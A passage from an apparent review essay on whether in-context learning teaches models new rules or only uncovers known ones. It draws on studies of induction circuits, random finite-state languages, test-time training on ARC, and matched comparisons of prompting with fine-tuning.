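Even the open models may not be using the map they appear to form. Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that a model can continue a random walk without a map. An induction circuit is a group of attention heads that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so copying from an earlier pair always gives a valid next word. Removing the heads responsible made performance much worse.

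Copying would also explain why models could continue a walk but not move two steps down, since the walk contains no pairs that are two steps apart. If Arditi is right, a grid-like pattern in the hidden states doesn't show that the model has worked out the layout in a form it could apply, and the model seems more likely to lack the ability than to have it and not use it.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, conclude that copying and a representation of the layout work side by side in Llama-3.1-8B. They mixed walks from a grid and a ring that shared the same 16 words. With an even mix, the hidden states showed both layouts at once, in separate directions, whereas the researchers expected copying to produce a single blend. Transplanting late-layer activity from a grid prompt into a ring prompt switched the model's preferences almost completely to the grid's neighbours,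 including pairs that had never appeared together in the ring prompt. The result for those pairs is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had probably appeared in the grid prompt that the activity came from.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the map can matter. They gave models up to 32 solved problems before the test problem. Each had its own random walk, examples of the rule and answer, with the words in different places on the grid. Accuracy rose in nine models, and the solved problems helped even when their layouts differed from the one in the test. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar with three problems and seen little benefit, but they had kept every word in the same place.

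The models relied on the map more when the prompt included solved problems. By the measures that Matsutani and colleagues used, the map was equally accurate with no solved problems and with 32. When the researchers erased the map from the hidden states, the probability of the correct answer dropped by more than when they erased random directions of the same size, and this difference was larger with solved problems in the prompt.

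This is the best support for the idea that demonstrations can help a model use what it has already inferred. That doesn't explain all of the improvement, since Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that the models also learned shortcuts such as eliminating unlikely candidates. They also report gains on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that each have their own rule, but they counted correct cells rather than solved puzzles. Copying the input unchanged would get 51% of the cells right on the first version of the test and 57% on the second.

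This result could also support the view that demonstrations can teach new rules. On that view, the solved problems taught the models a procedure for reading an answer off a map. Both descriptions can be true, because a model may infer one part of a task from the prompt and still have to learn how to use it.

### The right rule, wrongly applied

Small networks show the same separation more clearly. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on tasks with a known latent variable, the hidden quantity that distinguishes one version of a task from another. For linear functions, this is the list of coefficients w. They suspected that ordinary transformers do poorly on unusual inputs because the models compare the new case with the examples instead of working out w.

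To prevent this, the researchers split the network in two. One part compressed the examples into a short summary z. The other part received only z and the new input, not the examples themselves. This design did no better than an ordinary transformer, whether on inputs like those in training or on inputs three times as spread out.

On most tasks, a simple linear readout could recover the latent variable from the summary z, and extra training to encode it brought almost no improvement. But when Mittal and colleagues replaced the second part of the network with the correct formula, which for linear functions is w·x, the network handled unusual inputs far better and solved most of the tasks. The original network had found the coefficients but had not learned to multiply by them properly outside the usual range. The same problem could explain why the error of Garg and colleagues' network rose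 sharply when they tripled the size of the inputs.

Supplying the correct formula did not help in one case, where the outputs came from a small neural network and the latent variable was the full set of its weights. This was probably because the weights were too hard to infer from the examples. The models tested were also small and had no training on language, so the results show that a model can infer a latent variable without using it, but not how often this happens in a language model.

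### What the three views predict

One can blame almost any failure on unclear examples, or on the model not using a rule it had learned, so each claim needs its own test. To test for ambiguity, an experimenter can list the rules that fit the examples, find inputs on which those rules give different answers, and see which rule the model follows. To test for unused knowledge, the experimenter has to find the rule inside the model, or supply the missing part and see whether the model then does the rest correctly.

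The view that demonstrations only identify a known task can be stated precisely using the formula above and the pretraining support, which is the set of tasks to which a model's training data gives a probability above zero. If a rule r is outside this set, p(r) is zero, and no number of examples can raise it. Tong and colleagues point out that a model may still be able to do such a task if somebody breaks it into steps the model already knows. Success on a new combination of familiar steps is therefore compatible with this view, and a fair test needs a rule that is hard to break up in this way.

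Training a model on the same examples is the clearest way to tell the explanations apart, because it changes the model's weights without adding information about the rule. If the examples fit more than one rule, training on them can't establish which is correct, although it may change which one the model tends to apply. The table lists the results to expect under each view, with the two versions of the third view side by side where they differ.

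| Test | Demonstrations only identify a known task | Demonstrations can teach a new rule | Too little information, or an inferred rule goes unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules the model had not met in training | Failure, however many demonstrations, unless known steps can be combined | Improvement with more demonstrations, more reasoning or a better model | Improvement when the examples rule out competitors, or when the prompt states what the model failed to use |
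| Training on the same examples | Success where the prompt failed, because the weights can take in the rule | A small gap between prompt and training in capable models | No reliable gain if the examples are ambiguous; a large gain if the model was not using the rule |
| Tasks that need broad knowledge | Success only where training supplied the knowledge | Success on whatever the prompt covers | Improvement from a full manual or reference text, provided the model uses it |
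| Stronger models | Gains that fade on rules far from the training data | Gains on unfamiliar rules as well | Little gain on ambiguous examples unless the model's prior happens to suit the task; gains where use was the problem |

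## Tests with rules the model had not met in training

Testing whether examples can teach a model a rule it did not learn in training requires knowing what the training data contained. Nobody can be sure of that for a model trained on much of the internet, but experimenters can easily know it for a small network trained from scratch on artificial data, because they generated all the data themselves.

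### Networks trained on one kind of function

Garg and colleagues' networks learned new linear functions from a prompt after training on other linear functions. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested networks on kinds of functions that were not in their training. They trained three networks from scratch, using the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One was trained only on linear functions, one only on quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared inputs), and one only on functions computed by small neural networks. Each input was again a list of 20 random numbers.

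Each network's error fell almost to zero on the kind of function it had trained on. On other kinds, given enough examples, it did about as well as an ordinary model that fitted the training kind of function to the examples in the prompt. For instance, the network trained on linear functions fitted a linear function to quadratic data.

Suppose each input is one number instead of 20, the rule is to square it, and the prompt gives 1 → 1 and 2 → 4. The best-fitting linear function, w × x, has w = (1×1 + 2×4) / (1² + 2²) = 1.8, so it predicts 5.4 for an input of 3, when the correct answer is 9. If the prompt also gives −1 → 1 and −2 → 4, the negative inputs cancel the positive ones, and w and every prediction fall to zero. Wang and colleagues' inputs were also spread evenly around zero, so on their quadratic functions a learner limited to linear functions could do no better on average than always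 answering zero, however many examples it had.

When the networks trained on linear or quadratic functions were tested on a new kind of function, their error spiked at exactly 20 examples, as it does in linear regression. A function with 20 coefficients can pass through 20 points of any kind, but it often needs extreme coefficients to do so, and these produce very inaccurate predictions elsewhere.

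Wang and colleagues trained models on up to 1,000,000 linear functions, well past the threshold that Raventós and colleagues had found for generalising to new linear functions, and saw no improvement on quadratic functions or neural networks. They present this as refuting the earlier result, but the two are compatible because Raventós and colleagues drew their training and test functions from the same family. However, according to *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026), Goddard and colleagues found in 2025 that more varied training tasks let a model generalise to tasks outside its training distribution.

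Even within the linear family, a model may move away from the general solution as its training data grows. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studied kernel regression, a simpler method than a transformer, on the same kind of problem with 16 training functions. With little data, kernel regression learned the average of those functions. With more, it came close to a solution that also worked on new functions, and with more still, it memorised the 16.

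### Choosing the least bad rule

Language models are trained on many kinds of task, so Wang and colleagues also trained one network on all three kinds of function together. They tested it on four kinds it had not been trained on, including weighted sums of cubes and of square roots. Each time, its error was close to that of the best network trained on a single kind. It seems to have used whichever of the three kinds had the lowest error on the examples, even when none of them was right.

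They explain this with a theorem about networks trained on several clusters of linear functions. Let p(a) and p(b) be the weights that two clusters have before the prompt, and q(a) and q(b) their weights after it. Then

q(a) / q(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] × exp(M + E).

With enough examples, the term M favours cluster *a* if the inputs in the prompt look more like the ones that came with *a* in training. The term E compares errors, and Wang and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, it never counts against *a* when *a*'s function fits the examples better. The two terms can favour different clusters, so a model might choose a rule that fits the examples worse because the inputs resemble the ones that came with that rule in training.

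Every cluster in this formula comes from training, which fits the view that demonstrations only identify a known task. But the "task" here is a whole family of functions, and the network still uses the examples to find the best function in that family.

The mix of tasks in training also affects which task a model selects. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) derives a trade-off in giving unusual tasks more weight in training. This makes a model better at selecting the right task, especially when the test differs from the training data, but worse at generalising if training data is limited.

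### A pattern of repeated letters

A much simpler rule produced a more complete failure. Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on sequences made of three blocks, in which the third token of each block repeated the first. In the test, the third token repeated the second:

```
training:  aba cdc efe
test:      abb cdd ef?
```

The letters stand for any tokens. The two complete blocks in the test suggest that the answer is *f*. Wibisono and Wang tried eight networks, combining one or five layers with two sizes and two ways of encoding position. None was right more than 1% of the time.

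They also prove that more examples would not help. The training loss, which measures how badly the network predicts, is a sum over positions, so the network can minimise it one position at a time. The first token of a block is random, and so is the second, within the pairs that training allows. The third always equals the first, so a network that copies the token from two places back has zero loss at that position. Given *ef*, such a network answers *e*, however many *abb* blocks come before it.

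However, the proof has a gap, because the lowest possible training loss doesn't guarantee failure on the test. Another network could check whether earlier blocks had the form *aba* or *abb* and copy accordingly. It would have the same training loss, since *abb* never appears in training, and it would pass the test. The experiments show that the networks learned plain copying, and nothing in their training rewarded checking.

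Networks did learn to check which pattern a sequence followed when training rewarded it. In another experiment, half the training sequences repeated the first letter of each block (*abca defd*) and half repeated the second (*abcb defe*), so the network could use the first block to work out how to finish the next. The best five-layer network got 97% of one pattern and 98% of the other right, while one-layer networks could not distinguish the two. Wibisono and Wang did not test whether the five-layer network could follow a third pattern.

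A network can also fail when it has learned the right answer but the prompt uses a different format from the training data. Wibisono and Wang trained networks on sentences in which a word came first and its partner came last, with four other words in between. When a prompt listed the pairs side by side, accuracy was again 1% or less. The networks had learned the pairs only as the first and last words of a sentence.

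These networks were tiny, and real text contains many more patterns than one or two. Training on real text therefore favours learning to identify the kind of pattern in the input far more strongly.

### Rules that no text would contain

Wang and colleagues tested language models on an invented rule that almost certainly appears in no text. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Llama-3-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, uses 4,096 numbers per word. The researchers sorted random words into ten groups using a random weighting of the first 30 numbers, and gave each group an arbitrary token as its label. After as many as 1,000 examples, Llama-3-8B was right about 10% of the time, which is chance. The older Llama-2-7B did no better.

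The prompt format probably didn't cause the failure, because the model did far better when the same kind of prompt kept repeating ten word-label pairs and it only had to find an earlier copy. Writing out its reasoning probably wouldn't have helped, since a model has no obvious way to write down the numbers that represent words inside it.

The task may have been too hard. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 network on tasks of the same kind, and it solved new ones from examples. But its version was easier, with only 20 numbers per word and 10,000 words to choose from. So a transformer can learn to do something similar, but the comparison doesn't show that unfamiliarity was the only reason Llama did poorly.

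Models can handle prompts they have certainly never seen when the rule is more ordinary. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested the Pythia models, a family of open base models from 2023 whose training text is public. The prompts were strings of random tokens, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. In one prompt, the examples were "40 ids node" with the answer "ids" and "Tim crane yes" with the answer "crane". The rule is to give the second item, so the answer for "total mark Yolk" is "mark".

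The models could follow patterns in random tokens, so memorised text cannot fully explain their performance. But they did worse when the tokens were rare, whereas a program that copies the second item would do equally well with any tokens. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor an independent symbolic algorithm. Their result also fits the idea of learned families, because picking an item by its position is common in ordinary text, even if the items here were new.

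### Languages drawn at random

Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, drew the rules at random from a large set of very simple machines. Each machine has three states and reads a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* one letter at a time. The current state and the next letter determine which state comes next. Some states accept the string read so far and others reject it, and the strings that a machine accepts form its "language".

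In the first test, the prompt shows the machine's verdict after each letter, 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and the model has to supply the last one. The actual prompts had 30 letters. This shorter example accepts strings with an even number of *a*s:

```
a0 b0 c0 a1 b1 c1 a0 a1 b1 b1 c1 c1 a0 a?
```

The final *a* is the sixth, so the answer is 1.

Gupta and colleagues compared the models with n-gram counting, one of the simplest methods of predicting text. It finds earlier places where the last few symbols appear and predicts the symbol that most often came next. If that sequence has not appeared before, it uses a shorter one. The method does not represent states or even numbers. In the example, a 2-gram method uses only the final *a*. Because 0 followed *a* three times and 1 followed it twice, it predicts 0, which is wrong. A 5-gram method uses the last four symbols, *1a0a*, which appear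 once before, followed by 1, so it predicts correctly.

In the second test, the prompt contains 30 strings that the machine accepts and the first five letters of another. The model has to add between one and five letters so that the machine accepts the result. The table gives scores for some of the models and for the simpler methods. The models' scores come from the better of two prompts, neither of which described the machine. One prompt asked for an immediate answer and the other for step-by-step reasoning.

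| Method | Predicting the verdict | Completing a string |
|---|---|---|
| Searching all three-state machines | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| 6-gram counting | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| 4-gram counting | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| 3-gram counting | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| 2-gram counting | 74.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| o3-mini | 74.7% | 81.1% |
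| Constant or random answer | 68.9% | 53.3% |

None of the models, the newest from August 2025, matched 4-gram counting on either test. Size made little difference. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 scored 87.5% and 87.7% on the first test. Still, most models did much better than they would have by always giving the same answer, so they had learned something from the examples.

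Accuracy on the completion test went down when Gupta and colleagues put commas between the letters, so tokenisation, which can make a model read several letters as a single token, doesn't explain the result. Badly formatted answers don't explain it either, since the scores exclude them. Nor does a lack of written reasoning, since asking for it on the first test cut GPT-4o's score from 83.7% to 67.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86.9% to 74.2%, and left GPT-5's unchanged.

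Describing the machine did help the two reasoning models a lot. When the prompt explained that a three-state machine had produced the verdicts, GPT-5 scored 96.7%, level with the search through every machine. o3-mini rose to 92.4% on a version of the problem about a house with coloured rooms and portals between them. The examples had therefore contained enough information, and these models could use it once they knew what kind of rule to look for. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained almost nothing from the descriptions. On the completion test, even GPT-5 reached only 87.5%.

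The examples in the first test seem not to have led GPT-5 to the right family of rules. This conclusion fits its result better than Gupta and colleagues' broader one, that language models can't detect patterns from an unfamiliar source. Transformers can learn this family of rules. As Gupta and colleagues note, *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) found that transformers trained on random machines with 4 to 12 states learned new ones from a prompt better than n-gram methods did.

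Some of the languages may also have appeared in the models' training data. There are only 78,786 languages of this kind, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee any particular one was absent. If this affected the results, it should have improved the models' performance.

### Parity, mazes and vending machines

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, ran a much larger study, with 1.89 million test predictions from each of four models released in 2023 or 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. It left out reasoning models because an experimenter can't control how they reason.

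The nine tasks had exact rules. In one, the model decided whether a string of 0s and 1s had an even number of 0s. In others, it checked whether *abcabb* appeared in a longer string, whether one string was the reverse of another, or whether a series of moves led through a maze. Two tasks involved the balance in a vending machine. Prompts contained up to 100 examples. Some also described the task, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some replaced the description with random words.

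Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than a typical few-shot prompt contains. With that many examples, the models differed less in accuracy, and prompts with random words for instructions did as well, or nearly as well, as prompts with sensible ones. De Wynter explains this with a formula in which the probability of an answer includes one factor for the instructions and one for each example, so the instructions matter less as examples are added.

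This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a prompt only has to identify a task the model already knows, since a few examples should then be enough. It fits better with the theoretical paper *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), which argues that tests with few examples mainly measure whether a model can identify the right family of tasks, and that tests with more examples also measure how well it learns within that family.

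The models' learning was fragile, though. In learning theory, someone who has learned a task should make few errors wherever the new cases come from. When De Wynter drew test cases from distributions increasingly different from that of the examples, accuracy fell. It fell most with step-by-step reasoning and with prompts optimised by another procedure. A model that had learned how to count 0s should not be so sensitive to which strings it gets. With many examples, changing their order or the proportion of each label mattered little.

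Average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by up to 31%. On half the tasks, standard methods such as decision trees and nearest neighbours beat the language models' average. That average covers different models and prompts, so the best combinations of model and prompt may have done better. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

The study is weaker evidence about rules missing from training than its artificial data might suggest. The models had probably read about even and odd counts, reversed strings and paths through mazes many times, and some of the prompts stated the rule outright. The results are better evidence that a model can fail to apply a rule reliably to a long string of symbols even when it has met the rule before.

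### Rules built from familiar steps

A model may still be able to follow a new rule if every step in it is familiar. Xuhan Tong (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, shows mathematically that written reasoning helps when it divides a task into parts that are easier to learn and the prompt has good examples of each part. In practice, models can follow only some combinations of familiar steps.

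Few-shot learning can work when the judgement is familiar and only the labels are new. Wang and colleagues trained networks to calculate a number with a linear function, round it to get a category, and give that category's label. The labels changed from prompt to prompt, so the network had to find an example in the same category and copy its label. Networks trained with a wide range of labels could use completely new ones. But when the researchers replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, the networks failed even though the prompt contained the right label, and training with more labels did not help.

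This suggests that the large models in Jerry Wei and colleagues' experiments may have coped with the labels "foo" and "bar" by finding a similar case in the prompt and copying its label. Kossen and colleagues' test with two people's writing styles is harder to explain this way. Wang and colleagues answer that a model's training may have included other authorship tasks, which is possible but hard to check.

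One of the four unseen kinds of function in Wang and colleagues' experiments was the sum of a linear function and a quadratic one. The network trained on all three kinds of function had trained on many examples of both, but on their sum it did only about as well as the best network trained on a single kind. It had learned to choose between kinds of function, but apparently not to add them.

Llama-3-8B had similar trouble with words. Wang and colleagues gave it ordinary tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French, but spelled every answer backwards, so the model had to find the answer and then reverse it. With up to 128 examples, it was more likely to reverse the word in the question than the answer, and its accuracy was low even on that one-step task.

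Tokenisation makes both kinds of reversed word hard to produce, so it doesn't explain why the model tended towards the wrong one. The lack of written reasoning might explain it, because the model had to start spelling the reversed answer straight away, without first writing the answer in normal order. A larger model might not manage the combination either, since size was not decisive in Yang and colleagues' tests with invented word endings.

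## The same examples in the prompt and in training

If a model fails with examples in its prompt but succeeds after fine-tuning on the same examples, it already had the information it needed when it failed. The best-known comparisons don't test this directly, because they used far more examples in training than in the prompt.

### City 50337

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on clues that revealed a fact only when combined. In one task, the clues described an unnamed city, labelled "City 50337". One gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, and another said it was north of Kinshasa. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, with no clues in the prompt, and it answered Paris.

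The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 on all five tasks. The baselines are estimates of how often a model would answer correctly without having learned the hidden fact.

| Task | What the model has to infer | After fine-tuning | With up to 200 examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Which city a code name stands for, from distances and directions | Named the right city 56% of the time | Failed |
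| Coins | How biased a coin is, from single flips | Picked up the direction of the bias, but could not tell biased coins from fair ones | Failed |
| Functions | What a function with a made-up name does, from single inputs and outputs | Could define most of the simple functions | Above the baseline, but worse than fine-tuning |
| Mixture of Functions | Which two unnamed functions produced the data | Poor, but above the baseline | Above the baseline, but worse than fine-tuning |
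| Parity Learning | The values of hidden 0s and 1s, from whether sums of them are odd or even | Gave the right value an average probability of 80% | Failed |

The training sets were much larger than the prompts. GPT-3.5 trained on 5,045 statements about each city (roughly 1,000 facts in five phrasings each) and on up to 32,000 examples in Parity Learning. Prompts with 200 examples did little or no better than prompts with 10, so the number of examples was probably not the main obstacle. However, nobody tested prompts with thousands of examples.

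The model failed on Locations even though the examples held enough information to identify the city. Two exact distances usually leave two possible points on the globe, and a third rules one out, so 200 rough distances are enough to tell Paris from Tokyo. Parity Learning also needs few examples. If X₁ + X₂ is odd, X₂ + X₃ is even and X₁ + X₂ + X₃ is odd, then X₃ must be 0, which makes X₂ 0 and X₁ 1. But both puzzles take several steps, and the model had to answer without writing any of them down. Fine-tuning spread the work over thousands of examples, and afterwards the model could use what it had already worked out.

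Treutlein and colleagues give other reasons for caution. They ran the main prompting tests only on GPT-3.5, made no special effort to improve the prompts, and picked the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do. They also tried the stronger GPT-4o on Locations. With examples in the prompt, it did better than GPT-3.5 but still worse than a fine-tuned model.

Most of the information the fine-tuned models needed was already in their weights. For GPT-3.5, this included where Paris is and what people eat there. When asked to choose the local dish from five options, four of them from nearby countries, GPT-3.5 gave the right one a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. Training mainly had to link a new name to a city the model had already learned about. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*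 that a model can likewise learn a procedure by mapping new symbols onto a process it has already learned.

A model's earlier knowledge could also lead it to the wrong answer. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models identified it as Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. So the strong preferences that Si and colleagues found in prompted models can also survive fine-tuning.

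Fine-tuning can succeed in two ways. It can install a skill, by putting into the weights a rule that the model could not have applied before under any prompt, or it can uncover a skill, by getting the model to use a rule it had already internalised. In the City 50337 example, fine-tuning mostly uncovered existing skills and installed one new fact.

### Tasks with long manuals

Fine-tuning seems more likely to teach a model something new on Peng and colleagues' tasks, whose rules fill long annotation manuals. They fine-tuned FLAN-UL2, an open 20-billion-parameter model, on the training data for each task. In a second experiment, they trained it on all the tasks but one, then tested it on the held-out task with an instruction and no demonstrations. The table shows F1 scores for five of the 18 tasks.

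| Task | Demonstrations in the prompt | Trained on the other tasks | Fine-tuned on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FewNERD (classifying names into 66 types) | 1.8 | 38.7 | 67.4 |
| ACE 2005 (detecting events) | 0.5 | 29.0 | 70.5 |
| TACRED (relations between people or things) | 2.9 | 12.7 | 72.7 |
| SST-5 (grading sentiment) | 45.3 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| MATRES (order of events in time) | 29.2 | 57.6 | 35.9 |

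Fine-tuning brought FLAN-UL2 close to the best earlier systems on most tasks, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the problem is prompting, not the models. The middle column shows how much of the gain depended on learning the task itself.

Fine-tuning on FewNERD raised the score by 65.6 points. Training on other tasks raised it by 36.9 points, more than half as much, although almost none of FewNERD's 66 types appeared in those tasks. The model can't have learned FewNERD's own rules this way. It probably got better at following this kind of instruction, and perhaps at formatting its answers, since the scoring compared text and gave no credit for a right answer in the wrong format. The remaining points required FewNERD's own examples, and the model may have learned the dataset's rules from those. On TACRED, other tasks supplied only about a seventh of the gain. The ACE 2005 result is harder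 to interpret because the training included other tasks from the same collection.

MATRES is an odd case because the model did much better on it after training on other tasks than after training on MATRES itself. A fine-tuning run can go badly, so a low score afterwards doesn't prove that the model can't learn the task.

### Training on a single puzzle

Both of those studies used large training sets. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained on just the demonstrations that would otherwise go in the prompt. In test-time training, a model makes a temporary change to its weights for one task and then discards it. The researchers left out each demonstration in turn and trained the model to predict its output from the others. The training minimises

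−Σⱼ log p_θ(yⱼ | all pairs except the j-th, xⱼ),

where θ stands for the weights. This is the same p as in ordinary few-shot prompting, but here the examples change the function as well as its input.

They tested this on ARC, where each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. On a sample of 80 puzzles, test-time training raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 5% to 29%. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% on the full public validation set. Combining it with a method that searches for programs raised the score to 61.9%, which is about the human average. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's competition, test-time training had become a dominant approach among entries based on language models.

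The ARC result depends on more than the demonstrations. Akyürek and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on many artificial puzzles, then rotated, flipped and recoloured the demonstrations to make more training data. This builds in the assumption that the rule still holds after such changes. Without these extra versions, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 55% fewer puzzles.

BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult text tasks, gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers added no such knowledge about the tasks. With ten examples, test-time training raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy rose by 20 to 50 percentage points on some tasks, including one about closing brackets in the right order. Without this training, the model had the same ten examples in its prompt, so it must have been making poor use of them, or of what it already knew about brackets.

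When Akyürek and colleagues trained the model on separate input-output pairs, without the other demonstrations, it solved 38% fewer ARC puzzles. Part of the benefit of training therefore seems to come from practice in using examples in a prompt.

### Where prompting does better

Other studies found the opposite result. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, gave models problems with a hidden shortcut. For example, in

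(6 − 1) + (6 − 6) × (−10 + 1 + 2 + 13)

the second term is always zero, so the model can ignore everything after the plus sign between the brackets. The other tasks involved reading code, simplifying true-or-false expressions and deciding whether two cities are connected. Seven models received up to 32 examples in the prompt or trained on 1,600. On the last three tasks, all seven did better with the prompt. Qwen1.5-7B scored 98.0% on the cities with examples in the prompt and 78.8% after fine-tuning.

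In Yin and colleagues' results, fine-tuning was ahead on arithmetic by 21 to 40 points for four of the seven models, although they describe its advantage as slight. The fine-tuning may also have been weak, because each model saw the 1,600 examples only once. Qwen1.5-7B even fell from 71.9% to 41.7% on the true-or-false expressions after training. The shortcuts relied on rules the models had probably internalised, such as multiplying by zero. Prompting should do well here, because the examples only have to show that a familiar rule applies.

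Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on made-up facts. A model that learns that "femp are more dangerous than glon", for example, should be able to infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of such statements or put the whole set in the prompt, except for the largest set, where the prompt held only an eighth of the statements. In one test, the model was given the names of fictional celebrities, each followed by a description, and then had to choose the name that matched a description. It was almost always right with the facts in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. Prompting also did much better on syllogisms, though a smaller version of the model did better with fine-tuning on some of the tests.

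The fine-tuned model had stored the facts in a form it could only use in one direction. When the researchers had a model write out what followed from the same facts and added those inferences to the training data, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting, and in many cases better.

These tests supply facts and ask for consequences, which is different from inferring a rule from examples. A smaller experiment by Lampinen and colleagues is closer to that. They invented "derivatoids", a procedure that resembles taking a derivative but follows different rules. It turns 35ˣ into x³⁵ and sin(x) into meep(x), and it handles a product like this:

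35ˣ × sin(x) → sin(x) × 35ˣ + x³⁵ × meep(x)

With few examples, prompting scored higher than fine-tuning. Adding more examples hardly changed the score for prompting, while fine-tuning kept improving. The score measured overlap with the correct answer, so a model could score fairly well without getting the whole procedure right.

### Comparisons on equal terms

Some earlier claims that prompting generalises better than fine-tuning came from comparing very different models. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, point out that the prompted model was often GPT-3, which had about 500 times as many parameters as the fine-tuned one. They tested both methods on the same models, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and with the same number of examples, usually 16.

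One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The harder test used pairs that share many words, to catch models that judge by overlap alone. For models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning beat prompting on these pairs by 8 to 12 percentage points, while at 30 billion the two methods scored about the same. On a third dataset, about whether two questions mean the same thing, most models did no better with either method than if they had always given the more common answer. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the two methods generalise similarly and that both are unstable.

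Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) went further in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, using exactly the same examples in the same order in the prompt and in training. Each input was a pair of whole numbers below 100, and a straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated those labelled "Baz" from those labelled "Rud". Llama-3-8B learned the line about equally fast and accurately by either method, with up to 200 examples per label. This is consistent with the idea that demonstrations can teach a new rule, at least when the rule is as simple as a straight line.

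The two methods went wrong in different ways, however. When the true line was at 30° or 60°, the model with examples in its prompt gave answers that implied a line too close to 45°, which corresponds to asking which number is larger. Fine-tuned models showed a weaker bias towards 45°. Comparing two numbers is a common rule in any language model's training data, so the prompted model seems to have mixed this familiar rule with the new one.

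The order of the examples in the prompt also mattered. When the two labels strictly alternated, Llama-3-8B gave every new case the label that came next in the pattern, regardless of the numbers. The endings in the invented language's four examples also alternate, so a model that behaved this way would answer *gura*.

Fine-tuning made the network's internal representations of inputs with the same label similar, while prompting preserved more of the differences between them. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this could explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalise less well, but they did not test this explanation by changing the representations.

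The number of examples explains many of the remaining disagreements. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. It also tested a combined method, which fine-tunes the model on prompts that contain examples and gives it examples again in the test. Each cell in the table shows average accuracy with 30 examples and then with about 150.

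| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 37.2% → 37.6% | 57.1% → 56.6% | 64.6% → 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 27.3% → 50.7% | 52.8% → 69.7% | 62.6% → 72.6% |
| Both | 55.3% → 67.5% | 68.7% → 78.7% | 72.3% → 81.8% |

Prompting did better than fine-tuning with 30 examples, but it did not improve with the additional examples, and fine-tuning overtook it. The combined method performed best throughout. It may also avoid a problem with ordinary fine-tuning, which Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found can make a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt.

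What a model learned in pretraining matters as much as the number of examples. When Bornschein and colleagues had Gemma translate English into Kurdish, extra sentence pairs made little difference, whichever method they used. Fine-tuning made translation from Kurdish slightly worse. They suspect that the model was mainly relying on its pretraining, and that the examples were too few to improve it much.

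Their other test had the opposite result. The model read a string of 20 binary digits and had to write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit, according to a running count. With 300 examples in the prompt, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma got barely 2% of strings completely right. After fine-tuning on about 100 examples, it got every string right, and the combined method needed only about 30 examples to do the same.

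In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) report a similar advantage for training on formal languages, which are sets of strings generated by an artificial grammar. Fine-tuned models did better than prompted ones on new strings from the same language. Their performance was also similar across model sizes and families, while results from prompting varied widely, so a failure to learn from examples in the prompt may depend more on the particular model than on the rule.

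### Telling installing from uncovering

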